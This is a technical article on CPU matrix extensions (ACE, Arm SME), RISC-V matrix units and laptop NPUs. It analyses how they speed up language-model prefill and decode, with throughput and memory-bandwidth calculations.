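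The specification defines the result of an outer product but lets each chip maker decide how many clock cycles the operation takes. A cheaper design could reuse the multipliers in the core's vector units and fill the tile a few rows at a time, while a more expensive one could add a grid of 1,024 multipliers and fill the tile at once. Many server cores have two 512-bit vector units and can already complete two dot products, or 128 steps, per cycle.

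| How the core computes an outer product | Cycles | INT8 steps per cycle | Compared with two dot products |
|---|---|---|---|
| One row at a time, on one vector unit | 16 | 64 | half as fast |
| Two rows at a time, on both vector units | 8 | 128 | the same |
| Whole grid at once | 1 | 1,024 | 8 times as fast |

Even the expensive design reaches a factor of 8, not 16, and only matches the peak that Xeons with AMX have offered since 2023. The cheap designs would still save some energy, because the core would read each input once for 16 uses instead of once per use.

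### Can a tile hold enough work?

XPU.pub expects ACE to speed up AI models only modestly, because ACE has no instruction to load or store a whole tile. A program must move the totals to vector registers one row at a time, which takes 16 moves per tile. If those moves are the slow part, XPU.pub argues, filling the tile faster achieves little, and a core could do about as well by computing row by row on its existing vector hardware while finished rows move out.

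This depends on how many outer products a program adds into a tile before reading it. In Falcon-7B, each total is a sum of 4,544 products. An INT8 outer product adds four products to each total, so the program adds 1,136 outer products into the tile before reading it.

The table below compares a core that computes the whole grid in one cycle with one that computes two rows per cycle on its vector units. The comparison assumes that each row takes one cycle to move, that the inputs are already in registers, and that only the vector design can move rows out while it computes. The last assumption deliberately favours XPU.pub's argument.

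| Inputs per result | Outer products per tile | Whole grid | Vector units | Gain from the grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 17 cycles | 16 cycles | none |
| 64 | 16 | 32 cycles | 128 cycles | 4 times |
| 256 | 64 | 80 cycles | 512 cycles | 6.4 times |
| 4,544 | 1,136 | 1,152 cycles | 9,088 cycles | 7.9 times |

XPU.pub's argument holds for a tile that receives a single outer product, but for a layer the size of Falcon-7B's, reading the results takes little more than 1% of the time. Programs often split long sums into stretches to keep the data in nearby caches, and then they also have to move partial totals back into the tile. With stretches of 256 inputs, there are 32 moves for every 64 outer products, and the grid is still 5.3 times as fast. Some of these moves are useful anyway, because the usual next step, such as rounding the 32-bit totals back to a short format, takes place in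 vector registers. On current Xeons, a tile's contents can reach those registers only through memory.

Supplying the inputs is likely to be harder. Cui and Liu's arrangement of the AMX tiles needs 64 bytes of new input per cycle at full speed, because only four of the eight tiles hold totals. ACE can use all eight for totals, so that two registers from one matrix and four from the other feed eight outer products, or 48 bytes per outer product. That is a quarter less than AMX needs, but still far more than main memory can supply to each core, so ACE programs will need to use caches just as carefully.

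More tiles would further reduce the input needed per outer product. *x86 AMX/ACE with >8 tiles* (Ludloff, 2026) describes versions with 16 and 32 tiles and reports that such an implementation has been running "at large scale for some time", without naming the chip. With 32 tiles, the input per outer product could fall to 24 bytes.

During decode for a single user, only one of the 16 groups in the first register contains useful numbers, so an ACE instruction does no more useful work than a dot product. Like AMX, ACE would mainly speed up prefill and batched requests.

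XPU.pub expects ACE to add 3% to core area, which also fits the design without a new grid of multipliers. By the site's figures, AMX's tile storage alone takes up 3%, so the estimate for ACE appears to leave out such a grid. A chip maker that wants the eightfold gain would probably have to add an area closer to AMX's.

### Smaller numbers and shared scale factors

ACE also supports number formats that make a model's weights smaller, which raises the decode limit. The specification's list, reproduced in Mujtaba's *AMD and Intel arm x86 against the AI gap with ACE*, includes 8-, 6- and 4-bit floating-point numbers (FP8, FP6 and FP4).

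An FP4 number has one bit for its sign, two for its exponent and one for its fraction. It can only be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, or the negative of one of these. Weights are usually much smaller and vary in size from one part of a model to another, so a block of neighbouring weights shares a scale factor. In the microscaling (MX) standard of the Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes hardware designs, 32 numbers share one 8-bit factor, which is always a power of two. Here are four weights from such a block, with a scale factor of 1/64:

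| Original weight | FP4 number | Value after scaling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.092 | 6 | 0.0938 |
| 0.047 | 3 | 0.0469 |
| −0.031 | −2 | −0.0313 |
| 0.011 | 0.5 | 0.0078 |

The large weights stay almost the same, but the smallest loses more than a quarter of its value. Such coarse rounding can make a model's answers worse, so developers often keep sensitive layers in a longer format.

A block of 32 FP4 numbers takes 128 bits plus 8 for the factor, or 4.25 bits per weight. For the earlier example of a 100-billion-parameter model on AMD's EPYC 9996, the decode limit for one user rises as the format shrinks:

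| Format | Bits per weight | Size of the weights | Decode limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 16 | 200 GB | 8 tokens per second |
| INT8 | 8 | 100 GB | 16 |
| FP6 with scale factors | 6.25 | 78 GB | 20 |
| FP4 with scale factors | 4.25 | 53 GB | 30 |

XPU.pub describes ACE as the first CPU extension to define FP4 instructions, but these only convert between formats. *Add ACE v1 (AI Compute Extensions) support* (Gopalasubramanian, 2026) lists outer-product instructions for INT8, BF16 and FP8. A program would therefore read FP4 weights from memory and widen them to FP8 inside the core before multiplying them. This reduces memory traffic as much as FP4 allows but doesn't reduce the arithmetic. A separate 1,024-bit register supplies the scale factors during the multiplication, so the program does not have to apply them in extra steps.

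Programs that run language models on PCs already store weights in 4-bit blocks and unpack them with ordinary vector instructions. ACE would reduce the computation needed for unpacking but would not make the weights smaller.

### Chips, compilers and dates

AMD is the first of the two companies to give a date for a product with ACE. Its July 2026 roadmap lists the extensions as a feature of Zen 7 cores, which are due in 2028 in a server processor code-named Florence (AMD, 2026). TechSpot (2026) reports that Florence will come with both standard Zen 7 cores and the compact Zen 7c version. Zen 7 will also be used in two related server families, Ferrara for machines that host GPUs and Fidenza for running AI agents. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, gave no technical details of the extensions, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD reveals CPU architecture roadmap through 2028*, so it is unknown whether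 AMD will build the whole grid or reuse its vector units.

Intel has committed to supporting ACE in future CPUs, but HWCooling called its timetable unclear in May 2026. That July, Intel engineers posted the first ACE patches for GCC, a widely used compiler, according to Phoronix's *Intel Posts Initial GCC Compiler Patches For AI Compute Extensions*. Compilers translate source code into a processor's instructions, so programmers need compiler support to use ACE conveniently. An AMD engineer contributed related GCC patches later the same month. Gopalasubramanian, who works for AMD, wrote the equivalent code for the LLVM compiler, reusing parts of its AMX support. According to the whitepaper, PyTorch and TensorFlow, the main software frameworks for neural networks, will also support ACE. If that work keeps pace, much of the software could be ready before the first chips go on sale, whereas Intel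 had to wait for other companies to add AMX support to their programs.

How much ACE could help with training depends on AMD's choice. If a future server processor had 256 cores at the EPYC 9996's base clock of 2.55 GHz, each with a full grid, its BF16 peak would be about 670 TFLOP/s. That is eight times the estimate for the EPYC 9996 and a sixth of the figure for Nvidia's Rubin GPU. Ten thousand such processors at full speed would finish the 100-billion-parameter training run from the earlier example in about 10 days, instead of 83. At a fifth of peak, which is roughly what researchers have measured on Xeons with AMX, the run would take 52 days. Power limits would probably force a lower clock rate, and GPUs will also have improved by 2028. Even in the optimistic case, the owner of thousands of server CPUs could train mid-sized models but would not be competitive at the frontier.

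ACE may matter more for laptops, which never received AMX. AMD and Intel intend it for everything from laptops to supercomputers, and HWCooling thinks it could appear in all Zen 7 cores, including those in AMD's Ryzen laptop chips. On a laptop with eight 4 GHz cores and 100 GB/s of memory bandwidth, a model with 8 billion parameters in FP4 would take at least one second to read a 4,000-token prompt if each core had a full grid. With two full-width vector units per core instead, it would take at least eight seconds. In both cases, memory bandwidth would limit the answer to about 24 tokens per second.

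Laptop makers already sell machines with NPUs, which could do much of this work. But each vendor's NPU needs its own software, while ACE would give developers one target across Intel and AMD machines. XPU.pub doubts that this will be enough, because no popular Windows program yet depends on local AI. It also thinks both companies still have to explain to developers which jobs belong on the CPU and which on the NPU.

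## Arm's Scalable Matrix Extension in phones, laptops and servers

The Scalable Matrix Extension (SME) is the matrix extension of Arm, the British company whose instruction set is used in nearly all phones and Apple's computers. Like ACE, SME computes outer products from vector registers and adds them up in separate storage. SME is already available in tablets, laptops, phones and Chinese servers, while ACE is not yet on sale. In many chips with SME, several cores share one matrix unit, so a speedup measured on one core can be several times larger than the speedup for the whole processor.

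### Streaming mode and the ZA array

Arm announced SME in 2021. Remke and Breuer tested it on Apple's M4, the first chip to support it (*Hello SME!*, 2024). A program turns SME on with the SMSTART instruction, which puts the core into streaming mode and enables a block of storage called the ZA array. In streaming mode the core uses 32 vector registers that can be longer than its ordinary ones, and on the M4 they hold 512 bits each instead of 128. SMSTOP returns the core to normal.

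The ZA array is a square with as many rows as a streaming register has bytes. On the M4 it has 64 rows of 64 bytes, or 4 KB, which a program can treat as four tiles of 16 by 16 FP32 numbers. The main instruction, FMOPA, computes the outer product of two vectors of 16 FP32 numbers each and adds the 256 results to a tile.

An FMOPA takes four clock cycles, but the unit can start a new one every cycle. If every instruction adds to the same tile, each must wait for the previous one, so a fast program rotates through all four tiles. When Remke and Breuer used only one tile, the speed fell from 2,009 to 502 billion operations per second (GFLOP/s).

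According to Arm, chip makers can choose a streaming register length from 128 to 2,048 bits that suits their budget. Each doubling of the length quadruples the work per instruction, from a 4-by-4 grid of FP32 numbers at 128 bits to a 64-by-64 grid at 2,048 bits. Programs can adapt to the register length, so the same code can run on a small phone core and a large server core.

The second version, SME2, adds instructions that process up to four vector registers at once and collect the results in the ZA array. It can also expand 2-bit and 4-bit weights inside the core. On the M4, ordinary vector arithmetic reached only 31 GFLOP/s in streaming mode, about a quarter of the same core's speed outside that mode, while the grouped instructions reached 501 GFLOP/s.

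Remke and Breuer measured these speeds on one of the M4's performance cores, in billions of operations per second:

| Number format | Ordinary vector instructions | SME outer products |
|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 56 | 503 |
| FP32 | 113 | 2,009 |
| BF16 | 67 | 2,010 |
| INT8 | not measured | 4,017 |

Unlike Intel's AMX, Apple's unit multiplies FP32 numbers at full speed and also handles FP64. But the M4's arithmetic is no faster in BF16 than in FP32, so for AI work the shorter format saves only memory.

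### One matrix unit for several cores

Each Xeon core with AMX has its own matrix unit. Remke and Breuer concluded that the M4 instead has two, a fast one shared by its four performance cores and a slower one shared by its six efficiency cores. In their FP32 test, going from one thread to four slightly lowered total throughput, from 2,010 to 1,983 GFLOP/s. A fifth thread, which had to run on an efficiency core, raised it to 2,338, and further threads added nothing.

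SME's advantage over ordinary vector instructions is largest in single-core tests, because cores share the SME units and a single thread can use a whole unit. One M4 performance core is about 18 times as fast with SME as with vector instructions. All ten cores running vector instructions reach 656 GFLOP/s together, and the two SME units together are only 3.6 times as fast.

The larger M4 Pro has ten performance cores in two clusters. According to *Demystifying ARM SME to Optimize General Matrix Multiplications* (Deng, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the five cores in each cluster share one SME unit and a 16 MB cache. SME also allows one unit per core, as in Huawei's Kunpeng server chip. Intel's Xeons likewise have one matrix unit per core.

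### From Apple's undocumented unit to phones and servers

Apple had matrix hardware before Arm's standard reached any product. The M1 chip of 2020 contained a matrix unit that Apple never documented, and other programs used it through Apple's mathematics library, Accelerate. A programmer known as dougallj (2020) worked out the instructions by taking Accelerate apart and experimenting. *corsix/amx* explains that a CPU core issues these instructions but a separate unit carries them out. Programmers call the unit "Apple AMX", though it is unrelated to Intel's AMX.

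The M4, which Apple introduced in an iPad in May 2024, uses Arm's published SME standard, which replaced this guesswork. Remke and Breuer describe SME as similar at its core to Apple's older instructions, with many additions.

Android phones followed in late 2025. Arm launched its C1 family of CPU cores with SME2 that September, and MediaTek built them into its Dimensity 9500 chip. Customers had the first phone to use that chip, the vivo X300, by December, when Geekbench (2025) recorded SME2 support on one. Qualcomm's Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 5, which uses Qualcomm's own core design, also supports SME, as do newer versions of Huawei's Kunpeng 920, according to *SMEPilot* (Chen and Chen, 2026). Another Chinese processor, the LX2 in the LineShine supercomputer, also uses SME.

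Arm's next cores, the C2 family, allow two SME2 units per cluster. La Rocco's *Dimensity 9600 Pro* reports that MediaTek was the first chip maker to adopt the C2 cores, in the Dimensity 9600 Pro of September 2026. Xiaomi had already put two units beside the older C1 cores in its XRING O3 chip, according to Android Authority's *Is the AI chip dead?* (2026).

### When a shared unit speeds up a language model

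Feiyang Chen and Haibo Chen of Shanghai Jiao Tong University wrote SMEPilot, a program that runs language models on CPUs with SME and decides, for each calculation, whether to use the matrix unit, the ordinary cores or both. They first measured the speed of each on 16-bit matrix multiplication. Two SME units reached 2.92 TFLOP/s, eight ordinary cores reached 1.85, and the units and cores together reached 4.27, about 90% of the sum.

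Memory did not add up in the same way. The cores could read 247 GB/s and the SME units 224 GB/s, and using both at once gave no more than the cores alone. Chen and Chen put these figures into a model that combines the two ceilings on speed:

*speed = the smaller of (peak arithmetic speed) and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte read)*

In a 16-bit format, each weight takes two bytes and needs two operations per token, so a layer performs one operation per byte for every token it processes together. The formula then gives these speeds in TFLOP/s, ignoring everything the processor reads except the weights:

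| Tokens processed together | Cores only | SME only | Both | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | cores |
| 10 | 1.85 | 2.47 | 2.47 | SME |
| 512 | 1.85 | 2.92 | 4.27 | both |

With one token at a time, as in decode for a single user, memory bandwidth limits speed whether the work runs on the ordinary cores, the SME unit or both. Chen and Chen keep this work on the cores, which they found use the bandwidth slightly better. With ten tokens at once, arithmetic limits the cores but memory limits SME, so moving the work to SME helps but also using the cores does not. Reading a long prompt leaves memory bandwidth to spare, so the cores and SME can both work at full speed.

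SME is also slow at the steps between matrix multiplications. Chen and Chen timed an exponential function, which language models use to turn scores into proportions. The SME units ran it 4.1 times slower than the ordinary cores on the M4 Pro and 3.3 times slower on the Dimensity 9500. This fits Remke and Breuer's finding that vector arithmetic is slow in streaming mode.

SMEPilot uses these measurements in three ways:

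- It splits large multiplications in proportion to speed. At 2.92 and 1.85 TFLOP/s, the SME units should take 61% of the work. For a layer with 8,192 outputs that is about 5,000 of them, rounded to a whole number of tiles, so that both sides finish at about the same time. Without this split, one large multiplication took 1.46 times as long.
- It overlaps different steps of attention, the part of a language model that relates each token to the others. Attention multiplies matrices to get scores, converts the scores to proportions, then multiplies again. While the cores convert one block of scores, the SME units compute the next. Without the overlap, attention during prefill took 2.07 times as long.
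- It rearranges data for SME ahead of time. It packs the weights once, when the model loads, and writes each conversation's key-value cache in packed order from the start. When Chen and Chen packed the data just before each use instead, one decode step rose from 0.52 to 1.71 milliseconds.

A mixture-of-experts model sends each token to only a few of its many sub-networks, or experts, and some experts receive many tokens while others receive very few. SMEPilot therefore also decides where to run each expert, with the busy experts on SME and the rest on the cores.

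### Gains in prefill and decode

Chen and Chen compared SMEPilot with the default CPU mode of llama.cpp, a widely used program for running language models on ordinary computers. They ran the tests on an M4 Pro, a Dimensity 9500 phone chip and a Kunpeng 920 server, using two small models with 3 and 4 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion. They did not run every model on every chip.

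| Task | Average prompt, tokens | Average answer, tokens | Speedup over llama.cpp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about long texts | 3,324 or 7,338 | 4 | 1.13 to 3.56 times |
| School mathematics problems | 92 | 100 | 1.0 to 3.94 times |
| Long-form writing | 339 | 5,424 | 1.0 to 2.95 times |

Across the tasks, prefill ran 1.13 to 5.42 times as fast and decode up to 3.48 times as fast. The decode gains came from batching. On the mathematics problems, with only one or two requests at a time, SMEPilot decoded no faster than llama.cpp, as the model predicts. A phone usually answers one person, so its owner would see little of the decode speedup. A server with many users or an app that runs several requests in parallel could see more.

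Part of the advantage over llama.cpp has little to do with SME. On the largest prefill multiplications, SMEPilot sustained 4.10 to 4.44 TFLOP/s on the M4 Pro, 6 to 7.4 times the speed of llama.cpp's CPU code. llama.cpp therefore ran at roughly 0.6 TFLOP/s, about a third of what eight of the same cores reached in the earlier test. SMEPilot was 1.42 to 1.67 times as fast as Apple's Accelerate, which already uses SME, and this is a better estimate of what scheduling alone adds.

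The faster run also used less energy, taking 234 joules instead of 483 to answer questions about a 4,000-token text with the 4-billion-parameter model. In Chen and Chen's tests, SMEPilot reached 72% to 96% of the speed of the M4 Pro's GPU, which has a peak of 8 TFLOP/s. A laptop could therefore run a small model on its CPU while the GPU does something else.

The server results are the least informative, because Chen and Chen used only ten threads on the Kunpeng to match the other machines, and a server with every core busy would put more pressure on memory. SME in laptops changes very little for training, because it would take more than 900 M4 Pros at the measured 4.27 TFLOP/s to match the peak of one Rubin GPU.

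### What Arm's "up to six times" refers to

Arm's most quoted figure comes from *One year of Arm KleidiAI in XNNPack* (Iodice, 2025), a post on its developer blog. The post reports that Gemma 3, a small language model from Google, answered chat messages up to six times as fast with SME2 as without it on the same device. It adds that one core with SME2 can start summarising a four-paragraph page in under a second, but Android Authority noted that Arm did not name the CPU.

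The "up to 5x" claim has a different baseline. In *Unleashing Leading On-Device AI Performance and Efficiency*, Rosinger compares the whole C1 cluster with Arm's previous generation, so the figure includes any other improvements in the new cores. For single programs, Rosinger reports gains over hardware without SME2 of 4.7 times for speech recognition and for Gemma 3 chat, and 2.8 times for generating audio.

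SME2 speeds up a language model's prefill stage much more than its decode stage. Spinelli's *Gemma 4 on Arm* reports that, for the smallest Gemma 4 model, SME2 made prefill 5.5 times as fast on average but decode at most 1.6 times as fast. If a reply spends half its time on each stage, the whole reply is about 2.5 times as fast. The decode gain is still more than the memory rule alone would suggest for one user, probably because phones run heavily compressed weights, which take arithmetic to unpack, so memory is not the only limit.

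Results from an outside company were lower. Alipay, the Chinese payment service, tested a language model with SME2 on a vivo phone and found prefill over 40% faster and decode over 25% faster, according to a statement in Bergey's *Smarter, Faster, More Personal AI Delivered on Consumer Devices*. Bergey's own text gives a 40% cut in response time for the same collaboration, which is a larger gain, equivalent to a 67% increase in speed.

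SME2 can also speed up models that process images. PyTorch's *Accelerating On-Device ML Inference with ExecuTorch and Arm SME2* covers the model behind Instagram's cutouts feature, which separates an object from its background. On one core, SME2 cut the model's running time from 1,163 to 298 milliseconds in a 16-bit floating-point format (a 3.9x speedup) and from 556 to 304 milliseconds in INT8 (1.83x). With SME2, the 16-bit version was about as fast as the INT8 one, so a developer could skip converting the model to INT8 and checking that it still performs well.

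Adding more matrix hardware brings smaller returns. Android Authority reports that the C2 design allows two matrix units instead of one and a clock of up to 3 GHz instead of 2 GHz, which would triple peak arithmetic. But Arm claims up to 70% more AI performance than the C1 cluster in its internal tests. The site notes that a second unit helps only when software can divide the work between the two.

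### One programming target for every phone

Most phone chips already contain an NPU, which is usually faster than the CPU for large matrix jobs. Arm argues for running AI on the CPU because it gives software a single target, which is also the argument behind ACE. Every Android phone and iPhone has an Arm CPU, while NPUs differ between chip makers.

Developers rarely write SME instructions themselves. Arm maintains KleidiAI, a library of fast matrix routines, and has built it into the software that apps already use to run models, including Google's XNNPACK and LiteRT, Microsoft's ONNX Runtime and PyTorch's ExecuTorch. An app that uses one of these runs SME2 instructions on phones that support them and ordinary vector instructions on other phones, with no change to its code. Arm counts more than 12 such frameworks and 100 third-party apps.

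This lets some features work without a network connection. Envision, an app that describes surroundings to blind people, previously sent its pictures to the cloud. In a prototype that Spinelli describes, a phone with SME2 ran Gemma 4 on its CPU to produce the descriptions, so the pictures never left the device. Arm also says that a C1 CPU can remove noise from 4K video at about 30 frames per second while using about one watt.

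Arm has a commercial reason to prefer the CPU, since it licenses CPU designs, while MediaTek, for one, develops its own NPU. MediaTek's Dimensity 9600 Pro has two NPUs, and the company says the chip can run models of up to 30 billion parameters offline (Lilly, 2026, *MediaTek Dimensity 9600 Pro Goes 2nm With 30B-Parameter AI, 185 FPS Gaming*). The CPU is a better fit for short jobs and small models, where handing work to another unit takes more time than it saves.

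For now, SME is a common target only on expensive phones. Arm lists the iPhone 17, Apple's M-series devices and flagship Android phones as supporting SME2. Mid-range phones are due to get it later, and Arm expects more than three billion devices to have SME or SME2 by 2030. Chips also differ in which SME features they support. The Kunpeng that Chen and Chen tested has SME but not SME2, and the M4 lacks an outer-product instruction that keeps its results in FP16.

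### Matrix hardware from IBM and RISC-V designers

Ye and colleagues group the three RISC-V proposals with the approaches that IBM, Arm and Intel already use. Like IBM's POWER10, IME works within the vector registers, which saves hardware but limits the size of each multiplication. VME resembles Arm's SME, and AME resembles Intel's AMX, with tiles that load directly from the caches. IBM's mainframes share hardware more widely, with one AI unit, which peaks at 24 TOPS, serving all eight cores of the Telum II processor.

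A processor's peak throughput does not by itself determine how fast it runs a model. Ye and colleagues simulated a core with the same 4 TOPS peak as the M4 and little more than a third of the M4's memory bandwidth per core. It ran a small Llama 3 model 3.16 times as fast as the M4 and 3.08 times as fast as the POWER10. They attribute much of the difference to software that leaves the commercial matrix units partly idle. They also added their matrix unit to four open-source RISC-V processors. The work took three weeks for the most complex processor and three to five days for each of the others, with about 250 to 510 lines of new hardware code per processor. The unit draws about 1.5 watts. Its design is free to download, so a chip company can add matrix hardware to a CPU without a licence from Arm or Intel.

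## Neural processing units in PC chips

Many new PC chips contain a neural processing unit (NPU) as well as CPU cores. NPUs became a selling point in 2024, when Microsoft required a fast one for a new class of Windows laptops. They process prompts quickly and save energy, but memory limits how fast they can generate an answer, and few Windows programs need an NPU.

### A separate engine with its own compiler

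With a matrix extension, a program issues the multiplication itself and finds the result in the core's own storage. An NPU takes no part in running the program. It is a block of multipliers with a small memory of its own, and using it takes several steps:

1. A developer converts the model's weights to a short number format that the NPU supports.
2. The chip maker's compiler turns the model into a fixed list of calculations and data transfers, called a static graph.
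3. The application loads the graph through the driver, which reserves memory for it.
4. For each job, the CPU leaves the input in main memory. The NPU copies it into its own memory block by block, does the arithmetic and writes the results back.

The compiler plans every data transfer in advance, so the NPU does not need most of the circuitry that a CPU core uses to predict and reorder instructions. This saves energy on jobs that repeat the same calculation, such as blurring the background in every frame of a video call.

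The fixed graph also makes an NPU less flexible. For *Energy-Efficient On-Device RAG on a Mobile NPU*, Cheng and Lai (2026) built a program that answers questions about a collection of documents, and ran all three of its models on the NPU of a Qualcomm Snapdragon X Elite laptop. The language model's graph was limited to 4,096 tokens, so they had to cut the documents into shorter passages than a CPU version would use. They also had to load the largest model first, because any other order made memory allocation fail.

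Each chip maker has its own software. AMD even uses separate software for the GPU and the NPU on the same chip (Jun, Pang and colleagues, *HeteroMosaic*, 2026). Number formats differ too. *HeteroMosaic* describes earlier research in which Qualcomm's phone NPUs could not efficiently use the common 4-bit formats, where small groups of weights share a scale factor. Qualcomm's alternative applied one factor to a much larger set of weights, which made a small Llama model far less accurate, especially on reasoning tests. The earlier researchers designed a new layout to suit the NPU, but a layout like that may not work on a GPU.

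Microsoft's Windows ML is a layer of Windows that runs models on different makers' hardware. Blackwood, in *Qualcomm's Snapdragon X2 Elite and X2 Elite Extreme*, credits it with standardising access to NPUs. Windows ML still relies on a component from the hardware maker to translate the model. ACE would avoid this translation step on the CPU.

### Microsoft's 40 TOPS requirement

Microsoft introduced the Copilot+ PC label in May 2024. According to Microsoft's *Minimum system requirements*, a Copilot+ PC needs an NPU rated at 40 TOPS or more, 16 GB of memory and 256 GB of storage. A fast CPU or GPU does not make up for missing any of these requirements, according to fone.tips.

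PCs that meet Microsoft's hardware requirement get Windows features that Microsoft does not support on other PCs. Recall takes a snapshot of the screen every few seconds so that the owner can later search for something by describing it. Other features caption speech, generate pictures in Paint or adjust the camera image. Several run in the background for hours, so low power use matters more than speed. The requirement covers the size and type of memory but not its bandwidth, which matters most when a model generates long answers.

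Three families of laptop chips met the requirement in its first year, and all three makers have since released successors:

| Maker | First family to qualify | 2026 family | NPU rating of the 2026 family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualcomm | Snapdragon X (45 TOPS) | Snapdragon X2 | 80 to 85 TOPS |
| AMD | Ryzen AI 300 | Ryzen AI 400 | 60 TOPS |
| Intel | Core Ultra 200V | Core Ultra Series 3 | 50 TOPS |

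Qualcomm's *Snapdragon X2 Plus* lists the ratings for both Snapdragon generations, and Intel gives the figure for its own chips. The AMD figure is the company's claim, reported in Aggregoctt's *Intel launches Core Ultra Series 3 CPUs*. Intel's next generation, Core Ultra Series 4, will probably appear in January 2027, according to Roach's *Intel teases next-gen Nova Lake CPUs as Intel Core Ultra Series 4* (2026).

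Windows does not yet make use of these higher ratings. In December 2025, a Microsoft employee told a customer that no feature released so far needed more than the Copilot+ minimum (Microsoft, 2025).

### Why more TOPS do not speed up the answer

Microsoft (2026) put the Surface Laptop on sale in June. According to TechSpot, buyers can choose a Snapdragon X2 Plus chip and 16 to 64 GB of memory. The chip's NPU is rated at 80 TOPS, and its memory delivers up to 152 GB/s.

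A model with 8 billion parameters at 4 bits each takes up 4 GB, so a memory bandwidth of 152 GB/s limits decoding to 152 ÷ 4 = 38 tokens per second. Scale factors make the model slightly larger, which lowers the limit to about 36.

Each token takes two operations per parameter, or 16 billion. At 38 tokens per second, that is 0.6 TOPS, less than 1% of the NPU's rating. The rest of the multipliers are idle until data arrives. Prefill can use them, so its limit is 80 trillion ÷ 16 billion = 5,000 tokens per second.

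The same calculation for other Snapdragon chips, and for an imaginary X2 Plus with twice the TOPS, gives these limits:

| Chip | NPU rating | Memory bandwidth | Prefill limit, tokens per second | Decode limit, tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X Elite | 45 TOPS | 135 GB/s | 2,800 | 34 |
| X2 Plus | 80 TOPS | 152 GB/s | 5,000 | 38 |
| X2 Plus with doubled TOPS | 160 TOPS | 152 GB/s | 10,000 | 38 |
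| X2 Elite, model X2E-90-100 | 85 TOPS | 152 GB/s | 5,300 | 38 |
| X2 Elite, model X2E-96-100 | 80 TOPS | 228 GB/s | 5,000 | 57 |

To summarize a 4,000-token document in 300 tokens, an X2 Plus laptop needs at least 0.8 seconds to read the document and 7.9 seconds to write the summary. Doubling the NPU's TOPS would save 0.4 seconds. The X2 Elite with faster memory would save 2.6 seconds, although its NPU rating is no higher.

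*Snapdragon X2 shows where Microsoft's Windows 11 AI strategy is heading* (Huculak, 2026) reports that the X2 Plus ran AI models up to 95% faster than the previous generation in Microsoft's own benchmark. A gain of that size is plausible for work limited by arithmetic speed, but based on the memory figures, decode could be only about 13% faster.

### One model on three parts of a chip

Cheng and Lai compared the NPU, CPU and integrated GPU in a Dell XPS 13 with a Snapdragon X Elite chip. They ran Qwen3-4B, an open-weight model with 4 billion parameters, on each in turn. The model answered 120 questions from Wikipedia passages.

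| Average over 120 questions | NPU | CPU | Integrated GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill, tokens per second | 787 | 43 | 25 |
| Decode, tokens per second | 14.2 | 8.2 | 4.7 |
| Time per question | 9.5 seconds | 38.0 seconds | 63.6 seconds |
| Energy per question | 315 joules | 1,251 joules | 2,051 joules |

The NPU was 18 times as fast as the CPU at prefill but only 1.7 times as fast at decode. The whole laptop drew about 33 watts whichever unit did the work, so the NPU saved energy almost entirely by finishing sooner. It saved more energy when Cheng and Lai indexed ten company reports for search, which has no decode stage. The NPU took 12 minutes instead of the CPU's 94 and used a twelfth of the energy, because the CPU was mostly idle.

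All three units fell far short of their theoretical limits. At 4 bits, Qwen3-4B takes up about 2 GB, so the laptop's memory bandwidth would allow about 67 tokens per second. The NPU reached about a fifth of that. Its prefill speed corresponds to 6.3 TOPS, or 14% of its rating. Cheng and Lai attribute the modest decode gain to memory bandwidth, but if that were the limit, the three units would have decoded at similar speeds, because they share the same memory. Software overhead probably accounts for much of the shortfall, and the laptop's battery-saving power mode may have slowed all three units. If the X2 Plus also reached a fifth of its theoretical limit, the 8-billion-parameter model would generate about eight tokens per second instead of 38.

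The NPU's prefill advantage would probably be smaller than 18-fold against a better-optimized CPU program. The CPU version ran on llama.cpp at roughly 0.35 TFLOP/s, and llama.cpp also left much of the CPU's speed unused in Chen and Chen's tests.

The integrated GPU is not always the slowest processor. Jun and colleagues, some of whom work for AMD, tested AMD laptop chips. On one with a mid-sized GPU, sharing the work between GPU and NPU was up to 1.73 times as fast as the GPU alone and up to 1.78 times as fast as the NPU alone, which suggests that the two were about equally fast. The NPU still saves energy on AMD chips. *TileFuse* (2026) measured a 4,096-token prefill of Llama 3 8B on two of them and found that moving only the matrix multiplications from the GPU to the NPU cut energy use by 65% on one and 53% on the other.

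A language model graded the Wikipedia answers and scored the three units about equally. On 120 harder questions about company finances, the NPU gave substantive answers to 9% and the CPU to 44%, because the NPU's short context limited it to fewer and shorter passages. Cheng and Lai consider the refusals appropriate caution, but a user would get fewer answers.

### What Windows software does with the NPU

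Windows Central's *7 Windows apps that actually use your PC's NPU* includes Photoshop, which selects subjects and removes backgrounds on the NPU, and djay Pro, which separates the voices and instruments in a song. Norton's antivirus software uses the NPU to detect deepfakes and scams, and Cephable uses it to let people control a PC with head movements. Running these jobs on the NPU frees the CPU and GPU and saves battery. Most of these programs also work on a PC without an NPU.

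Microsoft's best-known AI product, the Copilot assistant, hardly used NPUs at first. In January 2026, Windows Central's editorial *2026* (2026) described it as entirely cloud-based and reported Dell's view that AI PCs were not working as a pitch to consumers. XPU.pub wrote that the AI PC "has so far flopped". In Digital Trends' *Microsoft is quietly giving up on Copilot+ PC branding*, a reviewer who owns a laptop with a 50 TOPS NPU reported using ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini far more often than Copilot.

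Microsoft stopped using the Copilot+ name on its new Surface machines in September 2026, although they still meet the requirement. The company gave no reason. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft quietly drops Copilot+ branding from its new laptops after two years* mentions poor sales and suggests that the label no longer distinguishes a laptop now that many processors reach 40 TOPS. A shortage of memory chips has also made 16 GB expensive.

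The best evidence that local AI may yet catch on comes from October 2026, when Microsoft showed a version of Copilot that can work with files on the PC and switch to a local model when privacy matters. In one demonstration it found tax documents, renamed them, put them in a single archive and drafted an email to an accountant, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft and Nvidia launch Surface Laptop Ultra with RTX Spark*. Some tasks will work offline. Microsoft is also adding llama.cpp to Windows ML, according to HotHardware's *Windows, Surface And RTX Spark Event*, which should make it easier for developers to run downloaded models. Microsoft promised the Copilot features over the following months, so it was not yet clear whether people would use them.

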